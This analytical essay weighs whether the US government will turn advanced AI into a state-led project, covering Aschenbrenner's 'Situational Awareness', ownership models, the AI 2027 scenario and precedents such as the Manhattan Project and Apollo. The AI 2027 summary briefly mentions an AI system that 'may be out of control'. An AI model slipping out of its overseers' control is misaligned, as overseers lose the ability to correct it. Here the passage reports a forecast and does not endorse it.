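# Will governments turn advanced AI into a state-led national project?

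## What a state-led AI project would be, and where AI is built now

In a state-led national artificial intelligence (AI) project, a government sets the goal of building advanced AI and controls the money, the people or the results. The usual comparison is with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have such a project under way by 2027 or 2028, and called it "The Project". In late 2026 private companies still build the most capable AI systems, largely with private money.

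Writers define a state-led AI project differently. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "US National Project" in which the government takes more and more direct control of AI development at home while trying to stop other countries from advancing. It might nationalise existing developers, start its own project or form partnerships with companies. Barnett and Scher think Washington is likely to try some version of this, and they warn against it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines a more extreme case, a single project under direct government control, and takes no position on how likely it is. A government partnership with several separate companies could therefore count as a national project for Barnett and Scher but would not fit Hastings-Woodhouse's description.

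Most of the predictions depend on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person. Since September 2026 US agencies have also used "Super Intelligence" as an official name for AI in general, so a federal document with that term in its title may be about ordinary software. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and a frontier company is one that builds such models.

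Mobilisation is the rapid redirection of money, people and industry to a goal set by the state. In early 1942, for example, American car factories stopped making civilian cars and turned to tanks and aircraft parts. The push for something similar in AI would come from national security elites, meaning the officials, officers, legislators and advisers who shape a country's defence and intelligence policy. In Washington they include White House security staff, the heads of the intelligence agencies and the members of Congress who write the defence budget, and they don't all want the same thing.

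### Who builds the strongest models, and who pays

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, lead the field. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts them with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. One of these, DeepSeek, was almost unknown until early 2025, when its sudden success cut the value of US technology shares by about $1 trillion. An official choosing China's national champion in 2024 would probably have picked another company.

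Estimates of how far the Chinese models trail depend on the measure. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI took 93 days to match a level previously associated with a closed American model. Its model, which is open-weight (anyone can download and run it), remains 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, put the general gap at four months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that US export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs, could widen the gap to nine months.

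The gap in compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is much wider. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing-cluster performance and China had about 15 percent.

Private companies are paying for most of the American build-out. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled what the four largest spenders told investors in October 2026 about their capital spending for the year, which is the money that goes on buildings and equipment:

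- Amazon: $220 billion
- Google: $195–205 billion
- Microsoft: $170 billion
- Meta: $135–145 billion

That makes $720–740 billion in all, nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). Some of this money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and some is spent abroad. Still, the total equals more than 2 percent of annual US output, which is a little over $30 trillion. Barnett and Scher put the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme at about half a percent each in their peak years. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, but they rent much of their compute from companies that are.

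The US government spends far less on AI than private investors do. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* reports nearly $300 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 and a little over $7 billion of direct federal AI contracts in 2026. The figures cover different years, and public contract records leave out classified purchases, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

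So AI development does not currently need government funding, but that could change. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after its investments, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13 percent in a day after disappointing results. If investors lost patience, the companies might ask the government for money, and the government could attach conditions.

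### From customer to owner

The lightest form of state involvement is buying AI from companies. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, US agencies use Anthropic's model Claude, including on classified systems. An agency that buys this way gets a product the company has already designed, with terms of use the agency may not like.

With regulation, the state sets conditions on what companies build for themselves. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of very large models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give government orders priority and direct some industrial production. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the order did not require companies to run any particular test. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

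Contracting goes further, because the state orders something that would not otherwise exist. The US Navy specifies a submarine and pays General Dynamics to design and build it, and the company cannot sell submarines to other buyers without the government's consent.

The US government also owns shares in companies. It holds 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, according to *The US Government Is Now a Shareholder in 26 Companies* (Moe On Margin, 2026), an article in an anonymous newsletter that draws on company filings. The size of a stake is a poor guide to the control it gives. The government's "golden share" in US Steel, listed in the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026), carries no ordinary economic interest but lets Washington veto certain business decisions. The legal basis for such stakes is also uncertain. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity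 Stakes* (Press, 2026) finds that the Pentagon has bought into key suppliers without ever stating what law allows it to, and that the likely justifications fail.

In a joint venture, the state and a company set up a new business together. In December 2025 Korea Zinc (2025), a South Korean metals company, announced a $7.4 billion smelter in Tennessee with the US Departments of War and Commerce. NAM's *Pentagon, Korea Zinc Partner on Tennessee Mineral Smelter* puts the Pentagon's share of the venture at 40 percent, and Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan, US Backing Korea Zinc's $7.4 Billion Tennessee Smelter* (2025) names the bank JPMorgan as one of the private investors. The model has spread to defence manufacturing. Williams (2026) reports in *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play* that President Trump announced the government will hold about 40 percent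 of a shipyard near Baltimore, where the defence company Anduril plans to make submarine parts.

Full nationalisation, the transfer of a company or its assets to state ownership, is at the far end of the range. Britain nationalised British Steel on 16 July 2026, after the company's Chinese owner, Jingye, had taken steps to close the country's last blast furnaces making steel from raw materials. An independent evaluation will determine whether Jingye gets any compensation, according to ABC News' *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity* (2026).

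Writers on AI often use the phrase "soft nationalisation" for state control short of a takeover, exercised through contracts, rules, security demands or small shareholdings. The Cairo Review's essay says it is already under way in the United States. The phrase is useful but easy to apply too broadly, because nearly every American industry has federal rules and federal customers, including industries such as restaurants that hardly anyone would call softly nationalised.

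### Six measures

Ownership alone is a bad test of control, since a small golden share can carry a veto while a tenth of Intel may bring very little influence. The Cairo Review's essay treats the real questions as who holds the models, who has access to them and who can authorize their release. Six measures cover these questions and the other things a state might control. The table applies them to Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and to an ordinary US airline.

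| Measure | Los Alamos | A US airline |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The Department of Energy, acting for the president and Congress | The airline's managers |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Passengers and investors |
| Who owns | The federal government | Shareholders |
| Who employs the researchers | A private contractor | The airline employs its own engineers and pilots |
| Who decides on release and use | The president and the armed forces | The airline, within limits that the aviation regulator sets |
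| How much is secret | Most of the weapons work | Little beyond commercial and security details |

Scientists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, work for a company and are not civil servants. The University of California, Texas A&M University and the research organisation Battelle formed the company, which has run the laboratory since 2018. The weapons work is still a state project, because the government chooses it, funds it and keeps the product. An AI project could be organised the same way, with researchers still on a company's payroll and the state in charge of nearly everything else.

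The relevant row for the airline is release and use. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes, and the aircraft did not return to American passenger service until the end of 2020. The regulator had a great deal of power over a private product, but this gave it no say in where airlines flew or what aircraft they ordered next. Similarly, a government that can block the release of an AI model has gained control on one measure, but whether it runs a state-led project depends mainly on who decides what gets built.

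Some cases will be harder to score than these. A company that hopes for defence contracts may adopt the goal it thinks the Pentagon wants without being ordered to. A well-hidden government project would also be hard to score, because it would leave few public traces on any of the measures.

### Three claims that people run together

Aschenbrenner's forecast, like most of its kind, claims that leaders will come to see AI as vital to national security, that the state will direct its development, and that this will happen fast. Each claim needs its own evidence. A speech comparing AI to the atomic bomb shows that the speaker thinks AI is vital, or wants the audience to think so. Showing that the state is directing development requires evidence of budgets, orders, and people who answer to a government official, and showing speed requires dates.

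Governments that consider an industry vital respond in very different ways. Britain took over a whole steel company to secure a domestic supply for construction and defence, while the United States, which wanted a strong domestic chipmaker, took a tenth of Intel and left its managers in charge. The Cairo Review's essay predicts that Washington will treat the leading AI companies as strategic infrastructure but leave them in private hands, reserving a takeover for a crisis. If that is right, officials will gain a say over release and more of the work will become secret, but the companies will still choose most of what they build, so there would be no state-led project even though leaders considered AI vital. In June 2026, *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* (Zhang, 2026) discussed reports that Washington and Beijing were both considering stakes in their AI companies,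 and argued that the strategies behind these similar-looking moves were quite different.

A government can take control of a company long before it owns it, as British Steel shows. Parliament gave ministers control of the works in a single Saturday sitting in April 2025. Ownership took another fifteen months and a further law, which ministers announced in the UK Government's *Bill that could nationalise British Steel takes first step through Parliament* on 14 May 2026. The Tennessee smelter, agreed in December 2025, should begin commercial production in 2029, but it is weak evidence about AI because heavy industry is slow to build whoever owns it. The steelworks is a closer guide because the plant and its 2,700 workers were already there, and only control had to change. Emergency powers over an AI company might come just as quickly, but bringing its budget, data centres and researchers under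 state direction would be a much larger job than taking over a steelworks.

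## The argument that the state will take over advanced AI

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take on that larger job before the end of 2028. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, and he says OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness* online, a 165-page monograph that made him widely known almost overnight, according to Fortune (2025). He now runs a $1.5 billion hedge fund that invests on the same view of AI, which gives him a reason to want others to believe in rapid AI progress. It's harder to see how an AI investor would profit from a government takeover, so he probably isn't predicting one to benefit his fund.

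Aschenbrenner devotes a chapter, *IV. The Project*, to the forecast that the government will take over advanced AI. He calls its main claim "not normative, but descriptive". He thinks a government project would be better than the alternatives, but he predicts it will happen whether people like it or not.

### The chain of steps

The chapter does not number its premises. In order, they come to roughly this:

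1. AI improves very fast, until it can do the work of software engineers and then of AI researchers.
2. Something frightening happens. A model helps a novice make a biological weapon, for example, or hacks critical systems on its own.
3. Leading scientists, executives and officials come to agree that AGI is close.
4. Officials conclude that superintelligence will be a decisive weapon, more like the atomic bomb than like the internet.
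5. They decide that the state must direct the work, because buying models and regulating companies won't be enough.
6. The government actually does it. Congress pays, the companies join and the researchers move somewhere secure.

Aschenbrenner calls Washington dysfunctional and expects it to act late and clumsily, then all at once, as he thinks it did with Covid and the atomic bomb. He also gives dates, which is unusual in this kind of writing and makes his predictions easier to check. The prediction about leaks to China comes from elsewhere in the monograph, and Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) lists it among his forecasts.

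| When | What Aschenbrenner predicted |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | AI beats people with doctorates at raw problem-solving and brings big technology companies over $100 billion a year |
| By mid-2026 | American labs leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party |
| 2026–27 | The mood in Washington turns sombre, and officials ask whether they need an AGI Manhattan Project |
| Late 2026–2028 | The Project gets under way |
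| 2027–28 | AI agents start to automate software engineering and other office work widely |
| 2028–29 | An "intelligence explosion" is under way, with AI systems doing the research that improves AI |
| 2030 | Superintelligence exists |

The deadline for the leak prediction has passed, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say with confidence whether it came true, because a successful theft might stay hidden for years. The prediction about The Project has two years left.

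### Why he thinks companies cannot keep control

The argument relies mainly on the threat of espionage. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Aschenbrenner thinks that no private company could protect its weights once stealing them became the top priority of China's intelligence service. Protecting them properly would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, limits on their freedom to leave, work inside secure government rooms, and physical defence of the data centres. He writes that security alone is, in some sense, enough to make a government project necessary, and he thinks the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs is fairly likely to be a major factor in triggering one.

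He also worries about who would control superintelligence. If it is the most powerful weapon in existence, a chief executive who controls it could overthrow the government without needing loyal staff, since AI would by then be doing most of their work. The armed forces could seize power today, but courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained them for a very long time. He writes that the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He seems to mean November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days.

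Aschenbrenner's safety concern is that competing companies will race each other. He imagines a week in which tests suggest that the next model may be going wrong, while according to an intelligence report, China has stolen the current one. Someone must then decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. He thinks ordinary regulation is too slow for such decisions, which call for something closer to a wartime chain of command. He admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent either.

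Rivalry with China is common to all these points. He thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive, and that a government could pool the researchers and chips of several democracies, then use some of the lead to work on safety. It could also offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves, as the nuclear powers did with civilian atomic energy.

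These are mostly reasons why the state *should* take over. They support a forecast only if officials come to share them, and the chapter offers little support for that beyond Aschenbrenner's confidence that people in Washington will agree with him once superintelligence is plainly a security matter. An official could accept all his claims about Chinese spies and still choose to give the companies a security team and a stricter contract instead of taking over their work.

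### What would prove him wrong

Some of Aschenbrenner's forecast is easy to test. He predicts that the leading labs will merge more or less voluntarily, Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster will go up in record time. If none of this has happened by the end of 2028, these predictions will have been wrong.

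Aschenbrenner is much vaguer about the outcome. He says it need not be literal nationalisation, and that the Pentagon's relationship with the labs might look like its relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. But Lockheed gets nearly three quarters of its sales from the US government, while Boeing gets only about a third of its revenue from defence and also sells commercial airliners. An AI lab on Boeing's terms could build secret models for the Pentagon while selling a chatbot to the public. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner calls the arrangement he has in mind "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reads the same chapter as a call for the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history. Both readings have some support in the text.

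Aschenbrenner also says the open question is when the government will step in, and he allows that it may not do so until the intelligence explosion has started. If 2028 ends with no Project and no superintelligence, his date will have been wrong, but he could still say that the state will take over once superintelligence is near. That claim would fail only if a company reached superintelligence, or came close, and the government left the company in charge.

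A fair test of the claim that the state will take over advanced AI by the end of 2028 would be whether, by then, a government official sets the goal for the most capable American models and controls the money, the researchers or the finished systems. A joint venture whose research plan needs the Pentagon's approval would count, but a contract for a classified version of a commercial model or a government power to delay releases would not.

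### Six steps at 80 percent

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the six steps has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of getting all six is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

or about 26 percent. Somebody who finds every single step likely should still bet against the outcome. The result is very sensitive to the inputs, though. At 90 percent a step it is 53 percent, and at 70 percent it is 12.

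One reply is that the steps are correlated. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, frightening demonstrations will be hard to avoid, and an official who has just watched one will be easy to persuade that AI is a weapon. If the first step has an 80 percent chance and each later one 90 percent, the total rises to 47 percent. If all six steps always happened or failed together, the total would be 80 percent. The multiplication already allows for this, because each figure is supposed to assume that the earlier steps have happened. But people who give 80 percent to every step have often considered each one separately and forgotten to raise the later numbers.

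The other reply is that several routes could lead to a state-led project. The Cairo Review lists four things that could push Washington towards much tighter control: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major training run that regulators learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Only the first closely resembles Aschenbrenner's frightening demonstration. Another route is economic. Claw Times reports that Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has said some kind of nationalisation might become imperative if a handful of AI companies came to run most of the economy. If one such route had an independent 20 percent chance of ending in a state-led project, the total probability would rise from 26 to about 41 percent.

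The routes in this second reply differ in how officials become alarmed, but they all require steps five and six, where officials choose to direct the work and then manage to do it. If each of those steps has an 80 percent chance, which may be too high for either, the total cannot exceed 64 percent, however many routes there are.

### Is AGI really that close?

Early critics mostly disputed the first step. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) argued that predicting AGI by 2027 required four leaps of faith, namely that the models of the day were as capable as a bright high-school student, that they could reason, that training data would not run out, and that researchers would solve hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. On the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles designed to defeat memorisation,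 the best model had scored 43 percent, compared with a human average of 84 percent. Kannegieter added that surveyed AI researchers did not expect the chance of automating work like their own to reach 50 percent until 2060.

Most of this is now out of date. In December 2024, less than five months after the article came out, OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 percent on the puzzles with limited computing power and 88 percent with much more. The evidence is even stronger against the claim that language models can't reason well enough to help with research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that about 80 percent of the acceleration comes from AI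 itself. The feared shortage of training data has not stopped progress so far, although the forecast Kannegieter cited gave 2028 as the likely date for the shortage.

Kannegieter was right about hallucinations, which models still produce. He was also roughly right that scale alone would not lead to AGI in three years without further innovation. Much of the progress since then has come from training models to reason at length before they answer, an innovation that arrived sooner than he expected.

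Kannegieter's view of governments is more useful now than his timeline. He wanted to counter the hype because he feared that leaders who believed it could justify almost anything, including nationalising labs. So he doubted step one but largely agreed with Aschenbrenner that believing it would lead to drastic action. Step one looks much stronger now than it did in 2024, so the link between belief and action needs more scrutiny than he gave it.

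### Who decides that AI is a security threat?

International relations scholars explain steps three and four with the theory of securitisation, in which leaders justify exceptional measures by presenting an issue as a threat to survival. This requires someone with enough authority to make the claim, something whose survival is said to be threatened (usually the state), and an audience that accepts the claim. The size of the danger doesn't by itself determine whether an issue is securitised. *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) gives the example of a power station near a border whose smoke kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the power station, but if a missile killed five of its people, it would seriously consider bombing the launch site.

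Deogin relies on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who asked why great powers so often fail to deal with threats to humanity as a whole. Sears examined ten cases, including the control of atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. In each he found one story in which the danger threatens everybody and calls for mutual restraint, and a competing story in which the nation must stay ahead of its rivals. When great powers preferred the national story, joint action failed, as it did in the 1940s when the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on international control of atomic energy. Sears counts the ozone hole and, with qualifications, biological weapons and nuclear non-proliferation as successes. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, notes that most writers on threats to humanity leave the idea of security unexamined, and that Sears was unusual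 in bringing an explicit theory to it.

Deogin accuses *Situational Awareness* of presenting the national story as a neutral forecast. It mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Deogin argues that if officials believe the forecast, they will start a race and then find that they need The Project to win it. Deogin therefore calls the forecast "performative", because it helps to bring about what it predicts. Stephen Clare replied that this argument treats the choice as one between stories and leaves out incentives. Aschenbrenner thinks an arms control deal on superintelligence would be unstable because breaking out of it would be so easy and so rewarding. If he is right, better rhetoric won't make such a deal stable.

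This criticism partly supports Aschenbrenner's prediction of what governments will do. Sears's cases suggest that great powers often treat new dangers as contests between nations, and Deogin says that AI already has a history of such treatment. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, which implies that officials take them seriously. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* criticizes both Aschenbrenner and a later scenario, *AI 2027*, for mixing speculation with security fears.

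But governments that accept that AI is a matter of survival could take exceptional measures such as export controls, secrecy rules, emergency spending or sabotage of a rival's data centres. None of these requires the state to direct what American companies build. The theory helps explain how Washington might get to step four, but is much less useful for explaining step five.

### The state's role in AI 2027

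In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell the story of an intelligence explosion month by month, with two endings. Like Aschenbrenner, they say they are predicting, not recommending. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027, and China steals the weights of one of its models.

Aschenbrenner forecasts that the government would take charge at that point. In AI 2027, the president considers nationalising OpenBrain but decides against it after advisers and technology executives warn that a takeover would ruin the company producing the gains. He settles for tougher security terms in its defence contract. Months later, a leak reveals that OpenBrain's newest system may be out of control, and the government puts several of its own people on a committee that oversees the company. The White House considers replacing the chief executive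 but drops the idea when employees protest. The president goes much further only in the more hopeful ending, where he uses emergency powers to shut down rival American projects and move most of their compute to OpenBrain.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, China goes further than the United States, and sooner. Its government nationalises AI research and sends all its new AI chips to the Centralized Development Zone, an enormous site that holds about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, summarises the plot as each government nationalising its efforts. That is accurate for China, but the American arrangement is closer to a joint committee, and the president is nervous about it. The American half shows that people who expect superintelligence very soon can still doubt that Washington would run the project itself.

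The technical developments in the AI 2027 scenario have been arriving late, though by less than its critics expected. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions for 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which a July update raised to about 75 percent. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up AI research by about 1.7 times, a level the scenario did not reach until five months later. They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI.

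The November forecast is about AI and assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it does not predict what governments will do. The faster progress it forecasts makes the first three of Aschenbrenner's steps more likely, but leaves less time for the sixth, which needs legislation, buildings and security clearances. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to start a couple of years before the intelligence explosion so that it could build a working merged lab. If the explosion begins in 2027, the government has already missed that start, and whatever it does will be more improvised than The Project he described.

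### Important, and still private

Someone can accept the first four steps without accepting Aschenbrenner's conclusion. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* accepts that investment will grow a hundredfold, that this will be enough for AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but still disputes the conclusion. SpaceX shows that the military can depend on a company without the state taking it over. The company launches American spy satellites and many of the armed forces' other spacecraft, and the Pentagon would struggle to replace it. The government pays for those launches and sets demanding conditions for them, but the company's managers choose which rockets to develop.

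*Soft Nationalization* predicts something similar for AI. It argues that Washington will tighten its control over the labs as its worries grow, and can meet its security needs in nearly every scenario without total nationalisation. This forecast can resemble Aschenbrenner's because both expect increasing state control, but in this one no single decision puts the government in charge of building AGI.

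Both sides could cite events in 2026. In *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, an April article for The Atlantic, Wong and Shroff suggested that Aschenbrenner may have been prescient. The defence secretary had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and senators had proposed that federal agencies study "potential nationalization". Some industry leaders were also discussing the idea. In March, Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quoted Altman as saying he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project. This matters for step six because a willing company is much easier to absorb than one that goes to court, but an executive risks nothing by making such a remark before anyone has made an offer.

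The question Aschenbrenner expected Washington to ask in 2026 or 2027 did come up on time, but The Atlantic answered it differently than he did. After about a dozen conversations with former officials, policy experts and legal scholars, its article concluded that a full seizure, with top researchers working in secure Pentagon rooms and the military controlling computing power, was "in all likelihood not going to happen", Claw Times reports. The Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes, and the AI industry is worth trillions.

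The article dismisses a seizure very close to the one Aschenbrenner describes, including the secure rooms. But it also sets out options short of seizure, and a defender of Aschenbrenner could count some of them as The Project on the Boeing reading. The government might regulate AI companies like electricity suppliers, with capped prices, take shares and board seats, or use emergency powers in a crisis. Some of the evidence for shares and board seats is thin. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, to its board, but as a director he answers to the company and its owners.

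Later reviews of Aschenbrenner's forecasts have mostly left open whether the state will take over. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, from mid-2026, finds that investment in AI has exceeded his forecast. It notes that The Project has not happened, but that national security involvement is growing and the forecast period has not ended. It says he was wrong to predict that open models would fade and leave the United States with a lasting lead, since Chinese open models were only three to six months behind. If anyone can get strong models, guarding the American labs protects less than he assumed, which weakens the case for a single secret project.

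Compensation is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because a government can take control of companies without buying them. In December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, President Wilson took over the country's private railways, which were among its largest businesses. The owners kept their shares, and Congress promised them an annual payment based on their earlier profits. The government ran the railways until March 1920.

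## How fast states mobilised for the atomic bomb, Apollo and Covid vaccines

Wilson took over railways that were already running, but to build the atomic bomb the US government had to create a whole industry in the middle of a war. This is the precedent that makes The Project sound possible. Aschenbrenner expects Washington to act late and then all at once, as he thinks it did with the bomb and Covid. The dates support the claim that it acted late, but it is more doubtful that it acted all at once.

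### Six thousand dollars for graphite

In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany seemed to be working on them. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, did not see Roosevelt about this until 11 October, according to Gosling (2010) in *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's official history. Roosevelt worried about finding the money, but changed his mind over breakfast the next morning and set up a Uranium Committee.

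Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the Committee on Uranium, was near retirement and felt no urgency, according to SHiPS Education's *The Committee on Uranium, 1939*. The committee released its first money, $6,000, in February 1940. Half came from the Army and half from the Navy, according to OSTI's *S1 Committee*. The money went to Columbia University, where the physicist Enrico Fermi needed graphite for his experiments on chain reactions. Private foundations were still paying for most American work on uranium.

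In June 1940, with France about to fall, the science administrator Vannevar Bush got Roosevelt's approval for a national committee on defence research in less than ten minutes. Uranium stayed a small part of the committee's work. Two expert reviews in 1941 disappointed Bush because the reviewers could not promise him a weapon in time for the war. In the first, they correctly predicted that a bomb would not be ready before 1945.

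Bush changed his mind in July 1941, when he saw a draft report by a British group, the MAUD Committee. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that one could be ready in about two years. On 9 October Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible, but not to start production without asking him again. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor two months later. On 19 January 1942 Roosevelt approved Bush's next report.

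Even then the Army was slow. The first officer in charge put off buying a good site in Tennessee to study it further. General Leslie Groves replaced him in September 1942 and moved to get the land within two days. On 28 December Roosevelt approved the full programme, including $500 million for plants. The first bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert in July 1945.

Roosevelt sent his note 29 months after Einstein's letter, and the project tested a bomb 42 months after that. If the real commitment came in December 1942, the delay was 40 months and the building took 31. Either count is defensible, since Gosling writes that "no single decision" created the project. The government committed itself in steps, and the last and largest step followed from the earlier ones.

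Congress had almost no part in the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein (2013) explains in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* that Roosevelt paid for the early work from discretionary funds, because Vannevar Bush thought that defending it before an appropriations committee would ruin its secrecy. Bush guessed that the project would cost $400 million, but it cost about $2 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque in February 1944 while remaining "completely in the dark" about what it was for.

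The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress better than from the Soviet Union, whose spies got deep into the project despite extreme secrecy and Army control. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's case for a government AI project, which relies heavily on keeping spies out. However, model weights might be easier to guard than the knowledge in thousands of people's heads.

### Apollo's short political life

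Apollo had two triggers, three and a half years apart. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and the United States set up its space agency, NASA, the next year. By 1959 NASA was studying a Moon landing, but Congress did not fund one until after Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961. That month President Kennedy asked for a space programme "in which we could win". The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* credits NASA's quick answer to its earlier studies. Kennedy proposed a Moon landing to Congress in May, and the first astronauts landed in July 1969.

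Apollo spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing. That year the programme took 2.2 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). Sources often give a figure about twice as high. CBS News' *Apollo 11* gives 4.4 percent of the federal budget, but that was for all of NASA.

Political support for Apollo faded before the rocket was ready. In 1967 Congress cut $517 million from NASA's $5.1 billion budget request. Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before* records that President Johnson, facing the cost of the Vietnam War and a deficit that might reach $29 billion, said he would not oppose the cuts. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972. The Planetary Society puts Apollo's total cost at $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars.

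NASA's Artemis programme has much the same goal as Apollo, to land people on the Moon, and this time the rival is China. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, writes that the United States funded Apollo "like a race it had to win", whereas Artemis funding started slowly and picked up only somewhat. Apollo cost about $290 billion in today's money up to its first landing, and he expects Artemis to have cost about $105 billion by the same point. Rivalry with China was evidently not enough to bring back 1960s spending on the Moon, so it may not be enough to produce spending on that scale for AI either.

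### Covid relief and Covid vaccines

The Covid response included both relief spending and vaccine development, which are very different tasks. In 2020 and 2021 Congress passed relief laws worth roughly $4.6 trillion, the largest of them within two weeks of President Trump's declaration of a national emergency on 13 March 2020. Most of this money went to households, businesses, and state and local governments. This shows that the federal government can spend enormous sums very quickly, but sending people money takes far less organisation than building something new.

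Operation Warp Speed, the vaccine programme, was much smaller. *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, reports at least $29.8 billion of commitments by the end of September 2021. That is less than 1 percent of the Covid relief money.

GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) describes the contracts with six private companies through which Warp Speed worked. Five companies took federal money for development work such as clinical trials and agreed to let officials into their factories. Pfizer took no development money but agreed in July 2020 to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, or $19.50 each. Officials knew much less about its progress than about the others'. Companies made doses while the trials were still running, so vaccines were ready to ship as soon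 as regulators approved them (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The government carried part of the risk that the doses would be useless. It also used the Defense Production Act to put all six contracts ahead of the companies' other orders.

US regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. Nobody had ever developed a vaccine so quickly. Three of the six vaccines the government had backed were in use in the United States by January 2022, so it had been wise to support several companies.

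Warp Speed is a borderline case of a state-led project. The government set the goal, paid in advance and owned the finished doses, but did not own the companies or run their laboratories. An AI version might be a very large advance order for a secure military model, with the companies deciding how to build it.

The table puts the three programmes on one timetable.

| | Warning | Commitment | Result | Months of delay | Months of building |
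|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Einstein's letter, August 1939 | Roosevelt approves $500 million, December 1942 | First test, July 1945 | 40 | 31 |
| Apollo | Sputnik, October 1957 | Kennedy asks Congress for a Moon landing, May 1961 | First landing, July 1969 | 43 | 98 |
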